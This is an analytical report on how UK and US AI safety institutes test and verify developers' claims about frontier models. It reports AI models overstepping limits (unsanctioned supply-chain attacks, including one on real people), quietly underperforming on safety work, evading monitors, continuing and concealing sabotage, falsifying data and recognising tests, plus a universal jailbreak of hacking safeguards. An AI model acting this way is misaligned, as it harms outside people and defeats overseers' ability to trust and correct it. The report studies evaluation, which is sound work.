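For 3 of 10 this gives about 11% to 60%, and for 1 of 10 about 2% to 40%, so the ranges mostly overlap. If the two models were equally good and had finished four of their 20 attempts between them, a split at least as uneven as three to one would occur about 58% of the time. GPT-5.5's range also makes the comparison with OpenAI's test even less precise. Under the rule of one success in 16, a model with a true success rate of 2% would pass about one time in four, and a model with a true rate of 40% would almost always pass.

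How many attempts would be enough? Suppose the true rates are 30% and 10%, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference while accepting a 5% risk of seeing one that is not there. The standard formula, in which *p̄* is the average of the two rates, is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

which comes to about 62 attempts for each model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of one full-length range attempt with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 62 would cost about $5,300. That seems affordable for a question of this importance, though newer models may cost more and attempts take staff time.

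Testers can also learn more from each attempt by counting the steps completed instead of recording only a pass or fail. The gap between Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6's 16 is therefore probably more informative than their difference in completions.

The same caution applies to AISI's expert tasks. The published margins of error for pass@5 are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. The evidence that GPT-5.5 is better would be strongest if it solved every task GPT-5.4 did plus four more. But if two equally capable models differed on four tasks, the same model would solve all four one time in eight, so AISI was right to say that GPT-5.5's lead was within the margin of error.

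Intervals of this kind account only for chance. They do not allow for a different checkpoint, weaker prompts, a smaller token budget or a model that cheats, for instance by using information a real attacker would not have, which NIST has documented in agent tests. CAISI's scores for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench suggest how much the set-up can matter. CAISI reported 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9, on 8 July 2026, while a joint assessment with AISI published on 23 July reported 24%. A developer's score and an institute's could easily differ by as much without either having done anything wrong.

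Rerunning a developer's tasks is a more sensitive check than using an institute's own, because the luck of which tasks ended up in the set cancels out and only the variation between attempts is left. If the scores still differ by a wide margin, somebody has made a mistake or left something out. By that standard, neither institute has contradicted Anthropic's or OpenAI's scores for Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, but neither has published the kind of result that could have.

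### Open-weight models

Institutes are in a much better position to check open-weight models. They need nobody's permission to test them, they can be sure they have the version the public has, and other researchers can repeat their work. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled. Nearly all the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so these checks cover companies that have no agreement with either institute.

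CAISI's early evaluations compared models with American rivals more than with their developers' claims. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In December CAISI reported on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model at its release. It solved 40% of Cybench tasks, the same as DeepSeek V3.1 and far below the 73.5% of OpenAI's GPT-5, but on harder mathematics problems it came close to GPT-5 or beat it. The report did not give Moonshot's own scores for comparison.

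The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, went further by replicating one of the developer's results. CAISI (2026) reran GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced DeepSeek's score. CAISI did this to check that it had set the model up correctly, not to audit DeepSeek, so a mismatch would have pointed first to a fault in CAISI's own configuration. The match still gives some assurance that DeepSeek did not invent the score, and it makes CAISI's other results for the model more credible.

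Those other results were less favorable to DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's own data, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. To combine many tests into one number, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance of success is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and Opus 4.6 scored 999. A gap of 200 points means the stronger model has about three times the odds of solving a given task.

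The individual scores show where the difference came from.

| Test | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | science | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | science | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | mathematics | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking | 32% (estimated) | 46% |
| PortBench | software | 44% | 60% |
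| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |

The models are close on the first four tests, which are all public, and far apart on the last three, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, and the ARC-AGI-2 questions have had only limited exposure. Public questions may have been in DeepSeek's training data and raised its scores, but this cannot fully explain the pattern, because CTF-Archive-Diamond is public too. DeepSeek may also have chosen tests that suited its model, and some of the familiar tests are now too easy to separate strong models from weaker ones. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it probably did not pick the tests to get this result.

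CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score, but its own tests did not support the conclusion that the score encouraged. CAISI's cost comparison is evidence against a simple version of the charge that could be made against it, that it has an interest in finding Chinese models inferior because its mandate includes promoting American leadership. It found V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it judged most comparable, on five of seven benchmarks, although its report the previous September had faulted DeepSeek on cost.

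In its July report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, CAISI compared the developer's claims with its own findings. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, and that its capability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but disputed the comparison with Claude because GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, far below even the older Opus 4.6. CAISI also reran two of Z.ai's tests, GPQA-Diamond and a 2026 mathematics competition, and reproduced both scores.

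This is the closest either institute has published to claim-by-claim checking. But Z.ai had reported no results for hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI had no claims to check on the subjects that matter most for safety. Small testing choices can also change a score. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied for mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. An institute that tested without the prompt might have wrongly accused Z.ai of exaggerating.

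AISI reached similar conclusions about hacking with different tasks, which strengthens both institutes' results. On its shorter tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, a model four months older, and CAISI's hacking tests had also put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. AISI found a wider gap of nearly seven months on the long ranges, but treated this as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges. It also warned that it had probably underestimated the open models slightly because it had made no special effort to get the best out of them. Underestimating a model would make its developer's claims look more inflated than they are.

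The two institutes tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's launch. Moonshot released the weights only later, as TechInformed reported, so the testers had to work with an awkward hosting arrangement and could run only some of their tests.

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026, South China Morning Post) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. It gained full control of its target on none of the 41 weaknesses, while the best models did so on 20 on average. In The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, the same count as GPT-5.5 in April.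 The strongest models now finish in six or seven of ten. By the arithmetic above, a difference of seven finishes to one is unlikely to be luck (about a 2% chance if the models were equal), and six to one is borderline (about 6%).

The assessment found that Kimi K3 is well behind the best American models but can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network without help once it has access. The size of the gap depends on averages over a handful of tests, and the assessment describes its results as preliminary. It compared Kimi K3 with other models and did not check Moonshot's own scores, so it can help readers judge Moonshot's claims but does not replicate them.

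Closed models may soon be easier to compare in the same way. Anthropic included ExploitBench in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, so the company and CAISI now both use a benchmark whose tasks anyone can inspect. The results are still not fully comparable, because CAISI runs its own version of the software with a limit of 300 messages per task and an option that prompts the model to continue. If both published their settings and tested the same checkpoint, a difference between their scores would be much easier to explain.

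## Claims about safeguards and model behaviour

A capability score is a positive claim that a model solved a certain number of tasks, and anyone with the same model and tasks can try to reproduce it. Claims about safeguards and behaviour are usually negative, such as that testers found no general way past the safeguards or that the model showed no sign of working against its users. By Navaie's distinction, one successful attempt to find a counterexample refutes such a claim, but no number of failed attempts confirms it.

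Safeguards are also hard to check because people keep inventing new attacks on them. Checking behaviour is difficult too, since, as Rost warned, a model may act differently when it recognises a test.

### The test of GPT-5.5's safeguards

OpenAI uses refusal training, account monitoring and two more specific safeguards to keep people from using GPT-5.5 for hacking. A fast classifier flags conversations about hacking and passes them to a second model, which checks each response against OpenAI's policy and blocks dangerous ones. OpenAI also limits the riskier functions to security professionals whose identity it has verified. An internal review body concluded that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks".

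AISI tested OpenAI's hacking safeguards before the launch in April 2026 and got past them. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a class of forbidden requests. OpenAI reported in the system card that the technique drew prohibited content for every malicious hacking query the company had supplied, including in long sessions where the model was using tools. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI for the retest had a configuration problem, and AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked.

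The method combined a rerun with an own-test check, since AISI devised the attack and OpenAI supplied the queries. The result was hard to dispute because OpenAI had chosen the requests its safeguards were supposed to stop. The check confirmed that an earlier configuration had failed, but it left out the most useful step, which was to verify that the later configuration was better. The public had only OpenAI's word for that.

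OpenAI had other evidence for the later claim. It had hired outside testers to attack the safeguards, and the launch configuration blocked every serious jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from those campaigns. This shows that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses those testers had found, but it gives little indication of how long a new team would need to find another. The system card describes AISI's test separately from the campaigns, so readers can't tell whether AISI's technique was among the attacks that OpenAI confirmed it had blocked.

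A safeguard claim is easier to check when it states how much effort testers put into bypassing the safeguard. Suppose a team had attacked the final configuration for 100 hours and found no bypass. If every hour of work has the same small chance of success, the probability of finding nothing in *T* hours is e^(−*T*/*m*), where *m* is the average time a bypass takes. This probability falls to 5% when *T* is about three times *m*, so the 100 hours would show, with 95% confidence, only that a bypass takes more than about 33 hours on average. That is an improvement on six hours, and another team could test it, but it is modest protection for a popular product because many people attack it at once and the first to succeed can tell the others.

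Some developers already report how often attacks succeed within a set number of attempts. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan estimated how often attackers could hijack the model with instructions hidden in outside content, given 15 attempts per scenario. The rate was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An institute with the same attacks could rerun the test. Expert hours may become a less useful unit for measuring safeguards, though, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

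### Sabotage of safety research

AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, including safety research, and a model that sabotaged this work could make later models less safe without anyone noticing. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published on 27 April 2026, tested four Claude models for this behaviour. AISI compared pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 with the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It did the work as part of a continuing collaboration with Anthropic, which is relevant to its independence.

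AISI wrote 297 scenarios. Each cast the model as a research agent inside an AI company and gave it a whole task to finish without human help. The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work would threaten the tested model's continued operation. An AI grader searched the transcripts for sabotage, and people reviewed what it flagged.

No model sabotaged research on its own initiative. The grader had flagged a few cases, but the human reviewers attributed these to grader errors. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help with safety research, although refusals had been frequent in AISI's earlier rounds of testing.

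AISI then tested what a model does when sabotage is already under way. It had a separate model produce realistic records of an agent undermining its own task, then had the tested model continue from a chosen point. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026*, that point came after the first act of sabotage, after two-thirds of the acts, or at the end. Ideally the tested model would notice the damage and report or repair it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 0%.

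Mythos Preview was also much more likely to hide what it was doing. When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on, it reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI did not know why. It treated the continuation test as less direct evidence than the main test because a model may seldom have to continue from such a record, though this can happen when one model takes over a job from another.

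Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview could sometimes take concerning actions to get round obstacles to a task, and that it was better than earlier models at working around restrictions. Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, but did not believe these posed significant safety risks at this level of capability. AISI's results neither confirm nor contradict these statements, because AISI was looking for sabotage, which is almost the opposite of bending the rules to finish a task.

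The absence of unprompted sabotage is encouraging but weak evidence. If AISI ran each of the 297 scenarios once, finding no sabotage is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, and a large company's research agents may do thousands of tasks. AISI also acknowledged that it had covered only some of the ways a model might misbehave, and that all four models, when asked, could reliably tell its scenarios from records of real use.

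The model probably recognised the test from its tasks rather than from the software around the model. In an earlier AISI study, models did little better than chance at telling AISI's simulated coding environment from real records of its use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The tasks are harder to disguise because a test for sabotage has to include a tempting opportunity for it.

AISI ran the unprompted test on GPT-6 Astra before its release and again found no sabotage. Two months after the release, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it (Kovacs 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*). Both findings can be correct. Holding back may be too subtle for a grader checking for sabotage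 to notice, or it may happen only in kinds of work that AISI's scenarios left out. But anyone who took AISI's result as assurance that Astra would do honest safety research would have been wrong.

### GPT-6 Astra and its permissions

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it said the model was "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and stronger at staying within its authorised scope. In one of its main tests, OpenAI gave the models very hard problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system they had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did.

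After several incidents in which models under evaluation attacked real outsiders, UK AISI designed a test of the same general tendency. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) announced the result on 28 September. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target relies on, so the first victims are often volunteers who maintain free software and have nothing to do with the target.

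*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the model was given a hacking exercise, a list of the networks it was allowed to attack, internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident, and usually a summary of many failed attempts. Another AI model simulated the computers, websites and people, so nothing real was at risk. The team wrote 100 scenarios, ran each five times, and recorded how far each run went, from researching an outside project to trying to slip malicious code into it.

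Apollo Research, a private evaluator that specialises in testing for deceptive behaviour, also tested Astra for OpenAI. It gave the model a simulated research task and counted how often the model falsified the data.

| Tester | What the test counted | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | attacks on the planted system | 0% | 55.4% |
| OpenAI | attempts to get round a warning | 19% | 64% |
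| OpenAI | serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 34 | 73 |
| Apollo Research | runs with falsified data | 17 of 10,000 | 36 of 100 |
| AISI | attempts to deliver malicious code to an outside project | 29% | 6% |

AISI's result is the opposite of the others. AISI ran GPT-5.5 on a smaller set of scenarios, where it never reached that stage, so the rate rose with each model. This is probably the clearest public conflict between an institute's finding and a claim by a company that gives it access.

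OpenAI's claim covers many situations and AISI tested only one, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Astra may well behave better in an office and worse in a long, frustrating hacking exercise. Part of the gap could also come from ability. A model has to get through several difficult steps to reach the most serious stage, and some runs ended because the budget ran out while the model was stuck on one of them. A weaker model with the same inclinations would score lower. AISI's figures are therefore minimum rates, and comparisons between models reflect both willingness and skill.

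Astra's behaviour also depended heavily on its instructions. In the ten scenarios that had provoked it most in early testing, it reached the most serious stage in 26 of 50 runs. When the team told it in one added sentence that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the count fell to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs, which neither older model ever did. The only reply was an automatic instruction to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as consent in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated.

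OpenAI's system card at launch included results from an earlier version of AISI's test, which had caught Astra in 60 of 499 runs, or 2 of 500 with clearer instructions. The card gave no AISI figures for older models, so readers could not see that the test results conflicted with the claim of improvement until AISI published its own report 25 days after the launch. In the meantime, on 9 September, OpenAI had revised the card's alignment section to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

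AISI ran its test with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off, and Souly and colleagues thought those safeguards would probably have stopped much of the behaviour. The finding concerns the model's own inclinations, not what Astra does for ordinary customers. AISI did not test OpenAI's claim that its safeguards would catch this behaviour in practice.

### Models that recognise a test

Most of these results depend on whether the model took the situation to be real. Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by reading a model's written reasoning and counting the samples in which it mentions that it may be in a test. In the GPT-5.5 card, Apollo Research found moderate or stronger signs of this in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for GPT-5.3 Codex. (The two older figures are for pre-release versions.)

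Apollo also tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or do badly on purpose, when given an incentive. It told the model, in effect, that scoring above 50% would have unwelcome consequences. GPT-5.5 still scored 99.6%, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed awareness of a test, and some named it as a test for sandbagging. None did when Apollo removed the incentive. The result does not show whether the model is honest or is good at spotting this kind of trap. OpenAI wrote that it had no current evidence that GPT-5.5 had the misaligned tendencies or the long-range autonomy to sabotage internal research. The card reports no test of that statement by AISI or CAISI.

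At the same reasoning setting, Apollo found awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate rose to 50.6%. Apollo had three days for the whole evaluation, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. This also limits what the falsified-data row in the table can show.

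Evaluators can discard runs in which a model shows awareness that it is being tested. In its simulation of coding work, OpenAI saw such awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. When it compared only the tasks where neither model had shown any, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is a sensible check, but it removes only the awareness that a model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more than earlier models without visible reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. AISI's tools for searching whole transcripts sometimes missed Astra's remarks that its surroundings were simulated, so the team had to start examining each message separately.

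AISI's Astra study raises the possibility that a model behaves worse when it recognises a test, the opposite of the usual worry. Astra sometimes justified an attack by saying that its targets were simulated, so the 29% may overstate what it would do to real people. The team had made the simulation more realistic after the system card came out, and the rate of misconduct in its headline result was higher than before. That is some evidence against the idea that Astra misbehaved because it recognised the test, though the test had changed in other ways too.

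A model may claim that a situation is not real as an excuse for misconduct. Astra once dismissed a 64-character code as fake, saying it had only 63 characters. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had no part in the test. According to AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the model had referred to them as "personas". A model that treats real people as simulated is dangerous whether or not it believes they are, so testers cannot dismiss misconduct just because the model says "this is only a test".

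### How much behavioural tests can establish

In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu, two researchers at Lexsi Labs, argued in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that testing of this kind cannot support the most important safety claims. They accept that observing a model's behaviour is enough to show that it has an ability, or to put limits on bias. But they argue that it cannot show the absence of a hidden objective or of deception, because a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar instruments and found that many call for evidence that hidden objectives or deception are absent, without giving independent checkers the access they would need to supply it.

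The logic can be put in numbers. Suppose a test would expose a bad tendency with probability *d* if the model did nothing to hide it, and suppose a model that has the tendency recognises the test and hides it with probability *h*. A model without the tendency always passes. After a clean pass, the odds that the model has the tendency are the earlier odds multiplied by

1 − *d*(1 − *h*).

Suppose the tester's initial estimate was a 10% chance, and *d* is 0.9. If the model never hides, a clean pass lowers the estimate to about 1%. If it hides half the time, the estimate falls to about 6%. If it always hides, the estimate stays at 10%, so the test was a waste of effort.

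Seth and Sankarapu describe the last case. They are right that no clean pass can rule it out, but clean passes can still be informative because *h* is not always 1. Testers can lower *h* with more realistic simulations and raise *d* with a wider range of scenarios. However, nobody knows *h* for a particular model, and rising rates of evaluation awareness suggest that it could be growing.

Their argument hardly applies to GPT-5.5's safeguards, because a filter has no objective to conceal. AISI's difficulty there was the ordinary one that a weakness might take longer to find than anyone has spent looking. The argument is strong on sabotage. Both an honest model and a careful deceiver would produce AISI's result of zero in 297 scenarios, and Astra's later underperformance shows how a real problem can exist despite a clean result. The supply-chain study is the best counterexample, since behavioural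 tests alone produced evidence against a developer's claim, even though the model often suspected it was in a simulation. A government tester can therefore be more useful for challenging these claims than for guaranteeing them.

Seth and Sankarapu recommend looking inside the model to check claims that testing cannot. One tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern, such as deception, in the numbers a model computes while it works. In research they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if one response in a thousand were deceptive, only about one flagged response in eleven would be deceptive. Researchers also have to train a probe on known examples of deception, so it might miss kinds they have never seen. Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to verify such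 claims on their own.

Probes also require developers to give evaluators more access to the model. For the Astra study, AISI could read the model's full written reasoning, which is more than customers see and was essential to the findings about permission and scope. A probe needs the model's internal activations as well. Seth and Sankarapu found that independent evaluators do not routinely get such access under their current voluntary agreements.

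## Which models the institutes may test, and who can stop them

AISI learned a good deal about GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI let AISI staff read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI could have allowed less, and for a few weeks in the autumn of 2026 the White House asked American companies to give no access until its own agencies had finished their reviews. An institute can check a claim only with the access the developer gives it, so what it can access matters as much as whether it has access.

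### What access consists of

A closed model's weights (the numbers that make it up) normally stay on the developer's computers, and the institute's staff send the model tasks remotely. The developer therefore controls which checkpoint they test, which safeguards are active, and whether they see the model's reasoning or only its final answers. It may also be able to see the test questions, which is presumably one reason CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments.

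For GPT-5.5, for example, AISI and CAISI each received both the launch checkpoint and a reduced-refusal version. According to OpenAI, CAISI's experts probed the launch checkpoint by hand and, when it refused, switched to the reduced-refusal version. This is a sensible way to find out what a determined attacker might achieve, but anyone trying to reproduce the result would need to know when the experts switched.

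| What a checker might need | OpenAI's account of the institutes' hacking tests |
|---|---|
| the version that will go on sale | a "representative" checkpoint, for both institutes |
| a version that refuses less | yes, for both institutes |
| the requests that the safeguards should block | yes, for AISI |
| the final safeguards | a version with a configuration problem, for AISI |
| the model's written reasoning | not stated |
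| the number of days | not stated |
| OpenAI's own test files and scoring code | not mentioned |

"Representative" is OpenAI's judgement, and differences between checkpoints can matter, as they did for Claude Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the older one. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time, so luck alone could explain the change. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence of a real difference.

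A short testing period limits what an institute can find. AISI's quickest automated tests took one to two weeks in 2024. In three days, which is all Apollo Research had for Astra, an institute could probably run some prepared tests, but it would have little time to improve its prompts or investigate a surprising result, so it would likely underestimate what the model can do.

Anthropic has at times given much more access. In September 2025 it said that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, configurations that the public never saw, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The testers also had early safeguards and data from the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to what they found. This access suits a partner looking for weaknesses,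 and it would also help a checker see whether a weakness had survived from one version to the next.

### What a rerun would need

Even with generous access to a model, an institute cannot repeat the developer's tests without the test materials. OpenAI's cyber-range result for GPT-5.5 came from 15 scenarios with 16 trials each. To repeat it, an institute would need working copies of all 15 simulated networks, along with the prompts, tools, token budget and scoring code. OpenAI published only a sentence or so about each scenario. In "Printer Queue", for example, the model has to find a machine with a failed print job, take sensitive information from the job and use it to move to another machine. That is enough detail to judge whether the scenario is relevant, but not to rebuild it.

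Some of OpenAI's other tests would be easier to hand over than the range, and some much harder. OpenAI used four tests to judge whether GPT-5.5 could do the work of a good mid-career research engineer. One is a set of 30 data-science competitions from Kaggle, a public website, and an institute with enough computing power could rerun it without much help from OpenAI. The other three use the company's own work. The model has to reproduce changes to OpenAI's internal code, diagnose 41 real bugs from its research experiments, and explain 20 problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day.

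OpenAI could hardly publish those three tests, and it might not want to send them to a government either. An embedded assessor could rerun them inside the company, as could an institute's staff if they had permission to work there. With less effort, the institute could choose a random sample of the tests' tasks and watch OpenAI run them. This would expose a badly reported score, but the institute would still have to trust OpenAI's choice of tasks for the tests.

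Even a review would have helped with this part of the card. OpenAI introduced the results by saying it could rule out the "High" level of ability for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the previous model. The sentence is probably left over from an earlier card, and the results below it do cover GPT-5.5, but it doesn't give readers OpenAI's conclusion about the new model.

VulnLMP, OpenAI's name for its long campaigns against well-defended software, is the hardest test for an institute to repeat and may be the most important. It provided part of the evidence that GPT-5.5 was below "Critical". OpenAI ran many lines of investigation in parallel with a large computing budget, and used separate software to confirm whether an apparent weakness was real. An institute would need both the software and a comparable budget. If it ran a smaller version and the model failed, it would learn very little.

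Developers' public promises do not go this far. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI said that it "remains committed to working with UK AISI on safeguards", a promise to cooperate on one subject. It did not promise to give AISI the final configuration within a set time or to publish the result of a retest. Anthropic's 2025 account described what it had already shared but did not promise the same for later models, an omission that mattered to AISI a year later.

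### The agreements

CAISI has agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said the two older partnerships were continuing under updated memorandums of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

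Under all five agreements, CAISI may evaluate models before and after release and do related research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers "frequently" supply models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. Specialists from other parts of government may join the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. A developer that gives CAISI a model may therefore also be showing it to other agencies.

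The stated purposes are to share information, to encourage voluntary improvements to products, and to keep the government informed about AI capabilities and international competition. The announcement mentions no duty to submit every model, no minimum number of days and no right to the developer's test materials. CAISI could ask for all of these, and a company that wanted its goodwill might agree. (What the agreements let CAISI publish is a separate matter.)

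AISI's arrangements are also voluntary and cover fewer companies. Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July that the institute received recent "core" frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Microsoft and xAI, which have agreements with CAISI, were not on the list. Meta was on neither institute's list, although one of its models had got out of a test and exploited a weakness in an outside service that summer. The word "core" also gives companies some room to exclude smaller or more specialised models.

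### How Washington came to decide who gets a model

The White House had begun to control access to new models some months before it turned to AISI. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order promising a "voluntary process" for companies to share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out turning this into a licensing regime. Later that month, OpenAI executives said the voluntary process did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

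In the meantime, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that cut foreign users off from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. About two weeks later, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the request to OpenAI as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

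Washington lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access to end the dispute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In August, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that the two companies needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

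No law required companies to submit models to the American government for testing, but the government could still put strong pressure on them through its control over foreign access. A company that wants to sell a model abroad has good reason to show it to officials first. The same control applies to AISI, because a British civil servant testing an American model is a foreign user.

### Mythos 5.1

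Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable blocks sensitive work in hacking and biology that Mythos allows, and only selected American organisations could use Mythos. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI access to Mythos before launch, though it had given access to comparable American bodies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute.

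At the time, Anthropic gave no public reason for this. In its announcement, it said it was working with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". The Cabinet Office avoided criticising the company, telling ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release the previous week.

The timing made Anthropic's claims harder to check. In late July AISI had run 122 hacking tests on Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Seventeen of the 19 involved Mythos 5, including the supply-chain attempt on real people. Anthropic then published its own test. According to Ticong's summary, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test did not predict real-world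 behaviour.

This claim was about the problem AISI had found. AISI had results for the older model and a test that provoked the behaviour, so with access to Mythos 5.1 it could have checked whether misconduct had fallen by close to the amount claimed. Without access, it had no good way to check. It could have tried Fable 5.1, which was on general sale, but Fable's blocks would have stopped much of the work the test depends on, and a low rate of misconduct could have come from the blocks rather than the model.

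### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering the models launched that week, although neither company had confirmed this.

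The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official gave Politico a blunter reason: "Because they’re American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

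The security argument has some merit. If a new model can find weaknesses in widely used software, a government will want to repair its own systems before more people get the model, and every extra recipient makes a leak slightly more likely. But the argument is weaker for AISI than for a commercial customer, because AISI is a government body with close links to British intelligence and was using the models to look for the dangers that worried the White House.

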